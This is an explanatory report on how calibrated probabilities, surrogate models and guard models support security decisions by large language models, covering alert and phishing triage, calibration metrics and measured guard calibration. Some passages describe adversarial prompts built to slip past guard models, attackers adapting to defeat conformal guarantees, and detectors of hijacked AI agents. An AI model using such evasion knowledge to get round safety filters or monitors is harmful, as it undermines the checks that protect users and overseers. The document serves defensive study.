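# Explaining large models' security decisions with calibrated probabilities and surrogate models

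## Security decisions made by large models and the explanations attached to them

Security teams use large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to decide whether an alert signals an attack and whether an email is phishing (a message meant to trick its reader into giving up a password or money). AI companies use them to decide whether a request to another AI system is dangerous. Somebody then has to judge how far to trust the model's verdict. For alerts and emails, that person usually works in a security operations centre, the team that reviews security alerts and responds to attacks. A calibrated probability can help by showing how often verdicts of this kind turn out to be right. A surrogate model can also help. It is a simpler or more accessible model that stands in for the large one and indicates which parts of the input the large one seems to use.

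These models already do more than advise. Microsoft (2025) announced the general availability of its Phishing Triage Agent, which sorts emails that employees report as suspicious. In 2026 Microsoft documented a wider version that closes an alert by itself when it judges the alert false. Support for some cloud and identity alerts was in preview. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes automated safety checks on every user request to two of the company's models.

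It is much harder to establish how well such systems work in live use than to establish what they do. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 core studies and found that only a small subset came from production or the field. Benchmarks are more common. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 135 alert scenarios and 25 longer investigations. They used the junior analyst as their standard because junior work, such as sorting alerts, has the most room for automation. The newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, clearly outperformed the older ones, especially on the complex tasks.

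### Triage of an alert

Triage means sorting alerts or reported emails into malicious and benign, and deciding which need attention first. An alert records that a detection rule has fired, and most rules also fire on harmless activity. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built a test that resembles real triage. The model receives one alert and tools for searching the surrounding logs. It chooses what to look up, then returns "escalate" or "dismiss" with a justification.

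One of their alerts recorded a successful login to a mail server from an address inside the company network. The detector had rated its severity at 3 out of 15. An agent running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, searched the logs and found seven successful logins to the same account within three minutes. It proposed "attack" with a confidence of 0.95, on the grounds that the logins came too close together for a person and looked like a script. (Confidence here means any number a model or its wrapper gives for how likely its verdict is to be right, whether or not the number is accurate.)

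The alert was benign. A second agent, which received the evidence but not the first agent's private reasoning, objected that the logs showed no failed logins and no logins from outside, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same trace. A third agent then closed the alert with a confidence of 0.90. The first agent's wrong verdict had a higher confidence than that, and its reasons would have satisfied a hurried reader.

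A human reviewer of that system could read the whole exchange in a running record of the evidence, proposal, objection and decision. In Microsoft's product, an analyst who opens an incident sees a card with the verdict and the main incriminating evidence, and a button that shows the steps the agent took.

### Triage of a reported email

When an employee reports an email, the Phishing Triage Agent analyses the text, opens links and attachments safely, examines screenshots and checks Microsoft's threat intelligence. It returns "malicious" or "not malicious" with a paragraph explaining the verdict.

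*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reproduces the agent's rationale for labelling an email malicious. The email imitated a notice from DocuSign, the electronic signature service. The agent cited a link to a domain that did not belong to the company, urgent wording, and a plausible business pretext that the sender had probably abused to gain credibility. Analysts in the trial saw the verdict on their task screen and found the rationale in a text file, next to a screenshot, the raw email and a list of its links.

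Bono told the analysts that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and about 95% of its other verdicts were correct, but they saw no probability for individual emails. The figures matched each analyst's queue of 25 emails exactly. The agent had flagged five, four of them malicious, and cleared twenty, nineteen of them harmless. One number for each type of verdict is about the crudest form of calibrated probability. In the live product, analysts do not normally review the cleared emails, because the agent closes them.

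### Blocking of an unsafe prompt

A guard model classifies the prompts or answers of another AI system as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes two inputs, a written policy and the content to judge. A sample spam policy in OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants help making a link look legitimate so that people will enter their credentials. The policy puts this request in its most severe class, which calls for rejection and escalation.

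The operator decides how much the model returns. The most detailed format the guide suggests includes a label, the rules the model applied, a confidence rating in words, such as "high", and a rationale of one or two sentences. Osprey, an open-source rules engine from OpenAI's partner ROOST, can log the policy category and the rationale for human moderators to read.

Other guards return far less information. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama Guard 4 returns "safe", or "unsafe" followed by category codes. The sample refusal in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* gives the category "cyber" and one sentence explaining that the request could enable cyber harm, but no probability. A guard that returns only a label may still compute a probability. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the developers of that older guard used the probability of the first output token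 (a token is a word or piece of a word) as the score for "unsafe" and applied a threshold to it.

### Why a verdict is not enough

Analysts at a large organisation may face tens of thousands of alerts a day, but hardly any are attacks. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large site where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. Classifiers that seem excellent in theory fail in practice when attacks are this rare, as some invented counts for 10,000 alerts illustrate.

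| | Verdict "attack" | Verdict "benign" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really an attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Really benign | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are malicious, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of cases that should receive a label that actually receive it, here 90 of the 100 attacks, or 90%. Precision is the share of cases given a label that were labeled correctly, here 90 of the 288 flagged alerts, or 31%. Overall accuracy is nearly 98%, but a program that dismissed every alert would be 99% accurate.

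Precision depends heavily on the base rate. For the same model, with 90% recall and false alarms on 2% of benign cases, precision rises to 86% when 12% of cases are malicious, roughly the share that Bono found among reported emails. At a base rate of 0.01%, it falls to about one real attack in 220 flagged alerts.

The share of attacks in a benchmark affects how its results should be read. Tsegai and colleagues tested their systems on 1,247 alerts, of which 18% were attacks. Their best system, the design with the separate objector, flagged 230 alerts, and 218 of them were attacks. That is a high precision, about 95%, with false alarms on only 12 of the 1,022 benign alerts. At a site with one attack in every 10,000 alerts, the same error rates would give analysts about 117 false alarms for each attack.

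The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. A false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes to check, while an attack that the model dismisses may never be reviewed again. Bono built this difference into the trial's pay, which gave four points for catching a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one. AI companies make a similar tradeoff when they set their filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched that model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the filter, which then diverted about 85% fewer requests to a weaker model in the company's tests.

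A reviewer who sees only the verdict "attack" cannot tell the 90 real attacks from the 198 false alarms. The dismissals are worse, since ten attacks are among the 9,712 alerts that nobody plans to open. Tsegai and colleagues found that, with four of the five standard agent designs they tried, the agent dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when its searches had returned no records. An empty search may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place, so a reviewer who could see that a dismissal rested on one would have reason to reopen the case.

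### What a probability adds, and what a surrogate adds

A model's confidence is a calibrated probability if about 80% of the verdicts given 0.8 are right, and the match holds at other values too. A team can then accept verdicts with high confidence and send those with low confidence to people. The wrong verdict on the mail login, given 0.95, is not enough to prove bad calibration, since about one in twenty verdicts at that level can be expected to be wrong. Testing calibration requires counting right and wrong verdicts over many cases.

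A surrogate is used to explain what a large model based its decision on. In *SoK*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) class surrogates as post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces after the decision. In the classic form, the surrogate is something a person can read, such as a short decision tree that imitates the large model. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) study a newer form, in which an open language model stands in for a closed one that outsiders can query but not inspect.

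Attribution is a score for how much one part of the input changed the output. The simplest way to measure it is to delete that part and query the model again. With the DocuSign email, one would remove the link and see whether the verdict changes, then restore the link and remove the urgent wording. If the verdict barely changes without the urgent wording, urgency did not drive it, even if the model's written rationale cites it as a reason. The rationale is only more text from the same model, and OpenAI's guide recommends asking the model to decide first and justify afterwards.

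### Four questions that come apart

A study of these tools may show that the decision is right, that the probability is accurate, that the explanation matches the model, or that the reviewer makes better decisions. People tend to treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another, so a single invented case helps show how they differ.

Suppose an email filter relies almost entirely on the age of the sender's web domain. It flags a hundred emails from new domains at a confidence of 0.8, and eighty of them are phishing, so the probability is accurate. But one of the other twenty is from a dentist whose practice opened last week, and flagging it is a mistake. A surrogate model that attributes the filter's decisions to domain age still matches the filter on all hundred emails, including the dentist's.

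Suppose the filter attaches a rationale about urgent wording to one of the eighty real attacks. The decision is right, but the explanation does not match the model, which would have flagged a calm email from the same domain. The explanation might still help an analyst who doubted the verdict, who could reread the urgent sentence, notice the link beneath it and confirm the attack. But an analyst who sees 0.8 and a fluent paragraph on all hundred emails could accept every verdict, including the wrong one on the dentist's email. This is overreliance, which means following the AI's advice when it is wrong, and it can happen even when the displayed probability is accurate.

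Research has covered the four very unevenly. Tsegai and colleagues measured whether decisions were right and left analysts' use of the record to future work. Chlenski and colleagues measured how well one model's attributions match another's, and found that models that give the same answer often have different attributions. Security researchers long neglected the question of whether reviewers decide better. Nadeem and colleagues found user studies in only 14% of cases in the literature up to 2022.

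### What "scale" means

A method that works on a small classifier with a few hundred test cases can fail at scale for five different reasons.

The models differ most obviously in size. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and runs on a single graphics processor, while OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes versions with 20 and 120 billion. Larger models do not reliably perform better. When Tsegai and colleagues ran their design with the separate objector on several open models, one with 9 billion parameters beat others with 70 and 120 billion.

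Cost per query often becomes a constraint sooner. In the same study, triage with GPT-4.1 cost between $0.016 and $0.109 per alert and used roughly 5,000 to 34,000 tokens. At the upper price, 10,000 alerts cost $1,090. If explaining each decision required deleting 30 pieces of evidence one at a time and rerunning the triage after each deletion, that would bring the total to about $34,000. The same constraint applies to guard models. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches, and it uses small, fast classifiers to select what the larger model should review.

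Closed access also limits which scores a team can use. The interfaces to most widely used models give at best the log-probabilities of a few likely tokens, as Chlenski and colleagues point out, and the Claude and GPT-5 families give none. Without log-probabilities, a team cannot use the first-token score that works for Llama Guard 3 and must ask the model to state a number in its answer or run it several times and count the answers.

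The longer the input, the more an explanation might have to mention. Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, memory and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

The last kind of scale is the number of cases per reviewer. According to Bono, users at large enterprises report hundreds or thousands of emails a week. Alerts can reach tens of thousands a day. If each explanation took two minutes to read, reading the explanations for 10,000 alerts would take more than 330 hours.

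## How a model's judgement becomes a calibrated probability

No team can spend 330 hours reading a day's explanations, so it needs a way to choose which verdicts to review closely. An accurate probability for each verdict would help. To get one, the team takes the model's raw confidence, compares it with the outcomes of past cases, and usually has to correct it.

The number can be the probability that the case is malicious or the probability that the verdict is right. With two labels, converting between them is easy. An email with a 0.12 probability of being malicious gets the verdict "benign" with a confidence of 0.88.

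### Four sources of a raw confidence

To write its next token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. At the point where the verdict comes, a team can read off the probabilities of the label words. Some probability always goes to words that are not labels, so the usual method keeps only the allowed labels and rescales them to add up to 1. If m is the score for "malicious" and n the score for "benign", then

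p(malicious) = exp(m) / (exp(m) + exp(n))

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies this formula to nine guard models. Suppose a model gives "malicious" a probability of 0.54, "benign" 0.06 and all other words combined 0.40. The rescaled probability for "malicious" is 0.54 / 0.60, or 0.90. The 0.90 doesn't show that the model had a 40% chance of writing something other than a label.

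The score also depends on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the preceding text, using five open models and four sets of questions. The same answers had an average probability of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them. The chance that a right answer scored above a wrong one also rose, from 57% to 76%. If a team tests calibration with one prompt and deploys another, the calibration of the deployed scores is untested. Any reasoning the model writes before its verdict also counts as preceding text.

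Many closed models don't expose their token probabilities, but a team can ask any model to state its confidence as a number. The accuracy of that number varies widely by task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that the average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy at telling AI-generated portraits from real ones. In the question-answering tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the same model stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave the Ultra version 100 open conjectures in geometry. Its average stated chance of success was 62%, and it succeeded on 10%. Good calibration on someone else's benchmark is therefore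 weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated on a team's own alerts.

A model's stated confidence can also carry little information about the individual case. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a test in which six models had to guess an author's age. Their stated confidence was a much better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), rephrasing the request for a confidence number was alone enough to move between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. At that rate, rephrasing the request would change how 400 to 900 of every 10,000 alerts are handled.

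Neither stated numbers nor token probabilities are clearly better in general. Training a model on human feedback can damage the calibration of its token probabilities, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, and this sometimes makes stated numbers the better choice. But Kim and Kang found that the better method changed in 8 of 20 settings when they changed only the text before the answer. The two methods can be combined where token probabilities are available. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the midpoint of the range that each of the ten possible digits after "0." stands for, and averages these midpoints weighted by the digits' probabilities. If the model gives 60% to the digit 9 and 40% to the digit 7, the result is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.87.

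Another approach is to run the same case several times and count the verdicts. If 18 of 20 runs return "malicious", the agreement is 0.90. Twenty runs cost twenty times as much as one, and the result can be badly misleading. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions from three OpenAI models, with 50 samples per question. GPT-4.1, the model that misread the mail login, reached an agreement of at least 0.8 on 77% of the science results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those.

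Repetition averages out random errors, but it doesn't remove a misconception that every run shares. An agent that takes rapid logins as a sign of a script may do so in all twenty runs. Asking the model to reason at length may not help, since *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that written reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent. Ding's models are now old and the questions weren't about security, so the 48% should not be applied to triage, though the mechanism could well apply there.

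A team can also train a second model to predict whether the first one's verdict is right. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) did this with about 10,000 past answers per model, each marked right or wrong. The study found that models had almost no advantage in judging their own answers. A Llama model trained to predict which exam questions it could answer was right 77.6% of the time, while a Qwen model of similar size, trained to predict the same thing about Llama, was right 78.2%.

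A small predictor trained on records of eight models' past performance was better calibrated on an unseen ninth model than that model's own token probabilities. It transferred less well to new kinds of questions until the researchers adjusted it with 5% of the new data. Much simpler predictors can also transfer poorly. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), a linear formula applied to a model's internal state predicted the model's success on general-knowledge questions but failed on arithmetic.

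A second model's estimates are limited by the quality of the labels it learns from. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard model to estimate, from the first few words of an answer, how likely the rest is to be unsafe. For each partial answer, it generated 16 continuations, had a judge model label each one, and used the unsafe share as the training target. If the judge misses some kind of harm, the guard will assign it a low risk and still seem well calibrated, because its calibration is measured against the same judge's labels.

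### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out that no finite set of cases can test calibration at every value of confidence. Researchers therefore sort cases into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of the groups:

error = sum over groups of (cases in group / all cases) × |accuracy − average confidence|

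Suppose a triage model gives 200 alerts a confidence of 0.95 and gets 170 of them right, which is 85%. It gives another 100 alerts a confidence of 0.65 and gets 65 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, so the calibration error is (200/300) × 0.10 + (100/300) × 0, or about 0.067.

The error depends on how the analyst groups the alerts. If the model had been right on 85 of the 100 alerts at 0.65, the error would be 0.133 with the two groups kept apart. With all 300 alerts in one group, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 0.85, and the error would be zero because the overconfidence at 0.95 would cancel out the underconfidence at 0.65.

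The Brier score needs no groups. It takes the stated probability p for each case and the outcome y, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong, and averages the squared difference:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. In the original example, with 65 right at 0.65, the score is 0.1675. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected score for stating p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating confidence cannot improve the expected score. The second term reflects how uncertain the cases are. Replacing 0.95 with the accurate 0.85 removes all the calibration error in the example but lowers the Brier score only to 0.161.

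A Brier score reflects both accuracy and calibration, so it does not show on its own whether a model is well calibrated or simply accurate. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and one person on 200 multiple-choice questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 83% correctly and scored 0.103. The person answered 71% correctly but scored almost the same, 0.105, because they could better tell which of their answers were doubtful. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score a random guesser would get by stating 25% confidence every time.

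### Correcting the numbers

The standard corrections adjust the model's output without changing the model itself. They work on log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. If p is the confidence that the verdict is right, its log-odds are z = ln(p / (1 − p)), and the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts z back to p.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number T, the temperature:

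corrected confidence = σ(z / T)

A temperature above 1 pulls every confidence towards 0.5. The team chooses the T that gives the highest probability to the correct labels in a set of labelled cases. For the 300 alerts, the best T is about 1.65. It lowers 0.95 to 0.86, which is nearly right, but also lowers 0.65, which was already right, to 0.59. The expected calibration error falls from 0.067 to about 0.023. A single T cannot correct both groups, but temperature scaling often works well. Guo and colleagues used it to cut one image classifier's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%, and found that it usually matched or beat more flexible methods. Temperature scaling never changes a verdict, because the more probable label stays more probable.

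Platt scaling adds a second parameter:

corrected confidence = σ(a × z + b)

With a = 0.48 and b = 0.32, it turns 0.95 into 0.85 and leaves 0.65 unchanged. Two parameters can always match two groups, so the perfect fit here proves little. The extra parameter, b, is more useful when z is the log-odds of "malicious", because it then moves every case towards the same label. This can correct a filter's bias towards "malicious" and can also change verdicts.

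Isotonic regression fits a step function to the raw confidences without assuming a formula. The steps can rise or stay level as raw confidence rises, but never fall, and each is set to the share of its cases that were right. If alerts at 0.80 were right 90% of the time and an equal number at 0.85 were right only 80% of the time, the method would merge them and give both a calibrated confidence of 0.85. *Local Calibration* (2021) describes a simpler, related method, histogram binning, which resets every confidence in a bin to that bin's accuracy. Methods with many steps need more data, because each step needs enough cases for a reliable share.

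All of these methods need labelled cases that the model was not trained on and that come from the same mix as future cases. They can take any raw confidence as input, including a number the model states, although a stated 100% has infinite log-odds and so works better with bins than with formulas. In security, enough labels are hard to get. If one alert in 10,000 is an attack, a team would have to label about a million alerts to find 100 attacks. If analysts never open the alerts that the model dismisses, they also never learn which dismissals were wrong, so a team has to review a random sample of dismissed cases to calibrate the verdict "benign".

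Contextual calibration needs no labelled calibration data. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 classify short reviews as positive or negative, then replaced the review with "N/A". An unbiased model would give each answer a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. The correction divides each answer's probability by the probability that answer gets for "N/A". The results can then be rescaled to add up to 1.

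For a guard model, the effect can be large. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" a probability of 0.905 when the prompt was a single space. Suppose a real prompt gets 0.30 for "unsafe" and 0.70 for "safe". Dividing each by its blank-input probability (0.095 and 0.905) and rescaling gives "unsafe" about 0.80, which reverses the verdict. In log-odds, this correction is Platt scaling with the slope a fixed at 1 and the intercept b taken from the blank input.

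Calibrating without labels has limits. Zhao and colleagues note that removing a bias towards certain answers, which is their aim, differs from matching confidence to accuracy. A blank input may also favour one answer. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) tested models on whether one sentence follows from another and found that "N/A" paired with "N/A" looked like a match. It proposed dividing each answer's probability by that answer's average over a batch of real, unlabelled cases.

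Batch calibration could badly distort triage when attacks are rare. If 1% of alerts are attacks, a well-calibrated model gives "attack" an average probability of about 0.01. Dividing each label's probability by its average, then rescaling so the results sum to 1, would raise an ordinary alert's attack probability from 0.01 to 0.50. Liu and colleagues suspect that uneven mixes of safe and unsafe cases explain why batch calibration often did poorly on guard models.

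### What calibration does not guarantee

If 12% of emails are malicious, a filter that gives every email a 0.12 probability of being malicious is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it doesn't distinguish malicious emails from harmless ones. A filter that gives 0.80 to every malicious email and 0.05 to every harmless one separates them perfectly, yet its expected calibration error is 0.068, against zero for the useless filter. The Brier score, for which lower is better, ranks the filters correctly, at 0.007 for the good one and 0.106 for the useless one. A report of calibration error should always include a measure of how well the scores separate malicious from harmless cases.

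Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a filter is calibrated where 12% of emails are malicious, and it gives an email a 0.90 probability of being malicious. Before anyone looks at the email, the odds that it is malicious are 0.12 / 0.88, or 0.136. A probability of 0.90 means odds of 9, so the evidence in the email has multiplied the odds by 66.

If the filter is moved to a mail stream where 1% of emails are malicious, the starting odds are 0.01 / 0.99, or 0.0101. By Bayes' rule, the same evidence again multiplies them by 66, which gives odds of 0.667 and a probability of 0.40. The filter still displays 0.90, but most emails with that score are now harmless. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the correct probability would be below 1%.

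If the team knows the new base rate, it only has to add the same amount to the log-odds of every case. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes an algorithm that estimates the new rate from unlabelled cases by repeatedly reweighting the probabilities until the estimate stops changing. The algorithm assumes that the original probabilities were calibrated.

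The calculation also assumes that malicious and benign cases otherwise look the same as before. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that examine an AI agent's actions for signs that an attacker has taken control. One detector had an 88% chance of scoring a hijacked session above a benign one, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was only 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each real one. When they changed only the share of benign sessions that were hard to tell from attacks, precision moved between 3.9% and 11.7%. Adjusting for the base rate would not have accounted for this change, because the attack rate stayed at 2%.

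Even at a stable base rate, a model that is calibrated on average can be miscalibrated for some types of attack. For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.90 to 100 alerts, of which 90 are real attacks. Eighty of the alerts concern password guessing, and 78 of those are real. The other 20 concern stolen login sessions, and only 12 of those are real. The 0.90 is right overall but far too high for stolen sessions, where it should be 0.60. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression cannot fix this, because they give every alert scored 0.90 the same new probability. Liu and colleagues found similar variation in Llama Guard 3, whose error ranged from under 8% to over 33% across collections of prompts.

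The obvious remedy is to calibrate each type separately, but this splits up labels that are already scarce, and a new type of attack has none. With 20 labelled alerts and a true rate of 90%, the observed rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

### Conformal prediction and attackers who adapt

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, however bad the underlying model is. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) sets out the theory. In a simple version, a team takes 99 labelled alerts and gives each a surprise score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as its limit. If the limit is 0.70, the set for a new alert includes every label with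 a probability of at least 0.30. An alert with a probability of 0.95 for "attack" gets only that label, while one with a probability of 0.65 gets both labels and a person has to decide.

The proof assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. If the new alert is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, its surprise score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being within the limit. But the guarantee holds only on average over all cases, so where attacks are rare, even a program that dismissed every alert would meet it. Podkopaev and Ramdas also discuss setting a separate limit for each label, which requires enough labelled attacks. They concede that with two labels, a method that often returns both may disappoint.

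Some security researchers have adopted the general approach. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) adds a layer to an intrusion classifier that lets it abstain to control an error rate. But attackers adapt to the defence. A phisher whose emails keep getting blocked will change the wording, the links or the sender until something gets through. Because the new emails were changed to avoid being blocked, they tend to land among the most surprising ranks, and the 90% no longer holds.

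*CyberCane* (2026), a phishing paper, notes that reweighting the old cases can restore the guarantee for some kinds of change, if the team knows or can estimate how the mix has shifted. Reweighting works when the kinds of email people receive change gradually. It helps little against a tactic with no counterpart in the old data, since no weighting can make old cases resemble it. Temperature scaling and the other corrections fitted to labelled cases have the same weakness, and researchers rarely test for it. Only one of the eleven detector evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited included attackers who adapt.

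### Whether a probability explains a decision

Guo and colleagues wrote that calibrated confidence is important for "model interpretability", because it helps users establish how far to trust a network whose decisions are hard to interpret. The second half of that is sound. An accurate probability tells a reviewer how much to check. Suppose checking a dismissed alert takes 5 minutes and a missed attack costs 1,000 minutes of clean-up. Checking pays whenever the chance of an attack is above 0.5%. A dismissal at 0.99 is worth opening, and one at 0.999 is not. (The calibration has to be very good at that end of the scale. A mistake of less than one percentage point reverses the decision while barely changing the expected calibration error.)

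But a reviewer cannot tell from the probability what to check. Two alerts may both have a confidence of 0.60, one because half the logs are missing and the other because the logs are complete but a backup program could have left the same trace. The reviewer needs to find the missing logs for the first alert and ask about the backups for the second. For the mail login in the triage study, a confidence of 0.60 instead of 0.95 would have been a useful warning, but it would not have led anyone to look for failed logins, the check that settled the case.

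The probability may summarise everything the model took into account, but many different sets of reasons can lead to the same probability, so a reviewer cannot work backwards from it. A good probability also need not come from the model's reasons. Isotonic regression replaces the model's score with the outcome rate among earlier cases that had similar scores. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, an unrelated model predicted Llama's successes about as well as Llama did. Such a predictor can be well calibrated without any information about how Llama reached a particular answer.

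Probabilities help with attribution, as in the deletion test on the DocuSign email, because they can show changes too small to flip the verdict. But the explanation comes from comparing the probabilities, and it hardly depends on whether they are calibrated. Temperature scaling would change every probability but keep their order, so the same deletion would still cause the largest drop.

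## Measured calibration of safety filters, code models and alert triage

Most published measurements of calibration in security come from guard models, because developers often release their weights, which lets anyone read the token probabilities. Researchers have also tested models that judge their own code and, in one large study, a system that triages alerts. All calibration errors below are expected calibration errors, given as percentages.

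### Guard models

In October 2024 Liu and colleagues published tests of nine guard models on twelve collections of prompts and answers. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% on prompts, for WildGuard, and 11.4% on answers, for MD-Judge. Several guards gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%. The calibration error also depended on which chatbot had written the answers. For the original Llama Guard, it ranged from 10.5% to 49.4% across ten chatbots, so a company that replaces the chatbot behind its guard may need to recalibrate the guard.

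Liu and colleagues also used adversarial prompts, which attackers write to get past a model's safeguards. On these prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%. Most of this error must be underconfidence, with WildGuard giving low confidence to correct verdicts, because an F1 score of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the calibration error than the share of wrong verdicts. A team that sent low-confidence prompts to human reviewers would have sent many that the filter had already judged correctly.

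The errors in a 2026 comparison were lower but still uneven. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested 13 guards on seven collections and found average errors from 8.75% to 25.77%. The best was their own guard, LLaDA-Guard. Most guards read a text and predict the word "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, once on the assumption that the text is unsafe and once on the assumption that it is safe. The difference serves as the log-odds of "unsafe":

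log-odds = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

The score draws on the whole text, so a single alarming phrase should be less likely to push it to near certainty. Lek and colleagues also had the same model predict the label directly, which was less accurate. They did not report a calibration error for that version, so it is unclear how much of the better calibration comes from the new scoring.

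Calibration error varies widely between collections, which the averages do not show. Granite Guardian 2B had an error of 3.3% on one collection of answers and 65.4% on harmless prompts that only look dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. Newer guards are not reliably better calibrated than older ones. Llama Guard 4 had an average error of 12.7%, compared with 9.5% for Llama Guard 3.

These two studies don't clearly show how much guards have improved. On OpenAI's moderation collection, Liu and colleagues found an error of 33.8% for WildGuard, while Lek and colleagues found 20.6%. For Llama Guard 3, they found 13.9% and 7.1%, respectively. Both teams used the published versions of these guards, so the gaps probably come from how they set up the tests. The fall in the best average, from 14.4% to 8.75%, could have the same cause.

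Huang and colleagues report errors between 0.7% and 9.9% for ProbGuard on a different task, forecasting from the first ten tokens of an answer whether the rest will be unsafe. Llama Guard 3 had errors between 23% and 42% on this task, though its developers did not build it to make forecasts from unfinished answers. The target values come from a judge model's labels, which matched the existing labels in one collection 94.3% of the time, so some target values are wrong.

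Huang and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded on two sets of adversarial prompts. Without a guard, 53.8% succeeded on one set and 37.8% on the other. ProbGuard reduced these rates to 0.8% and 0.7%, and Llama Guard 3 reduced them to 3.7% and 1.2%. A guard can evidently block most attacks even if its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested general-purpose models and dedicated guards on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Of the five general-purpose models that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error, 12.7%, but missed the most harmful items, 54%. Llama-3.1-8B missed few harmful items but flagged 85% of the harmless ones. Its calibration error was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, a difference that the overall figure of 36.8% does not show.

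Hu then fitted one temperature for each general-purpose model, which cut the calibration errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Llama still flagged 85% of the harmless items, but with less confidence. The dedicated guards raised fewer false alarms and were better calibrated than the general-purpose models, but several missed more harmful content of kinds their documentation did not cover.

### Models that judge their own code

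A programmer could use a model's confidence in its own code to decide which parts to review. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) tested whether that confidence tracks vulnerabilities in code from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next. The first two models were old when the experiments ran in February 2026, so the rates below are probably out of date for current models.

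The three models wrote 36,000 programs for 100 Python tasks, each designed to invite a particular type of vulnerability. The researchers ran functional tests and exploit tests on every program, and counted it as secure only if it worked and no exploit succeeded. In a separate request, they asked the model how likely its program was to be secure.

| Model | Programs that were secure | Calibration error, all programs | Calibration error, working programs only |
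|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 14% | 46% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17% | 25% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 6% | 41% | 29% |

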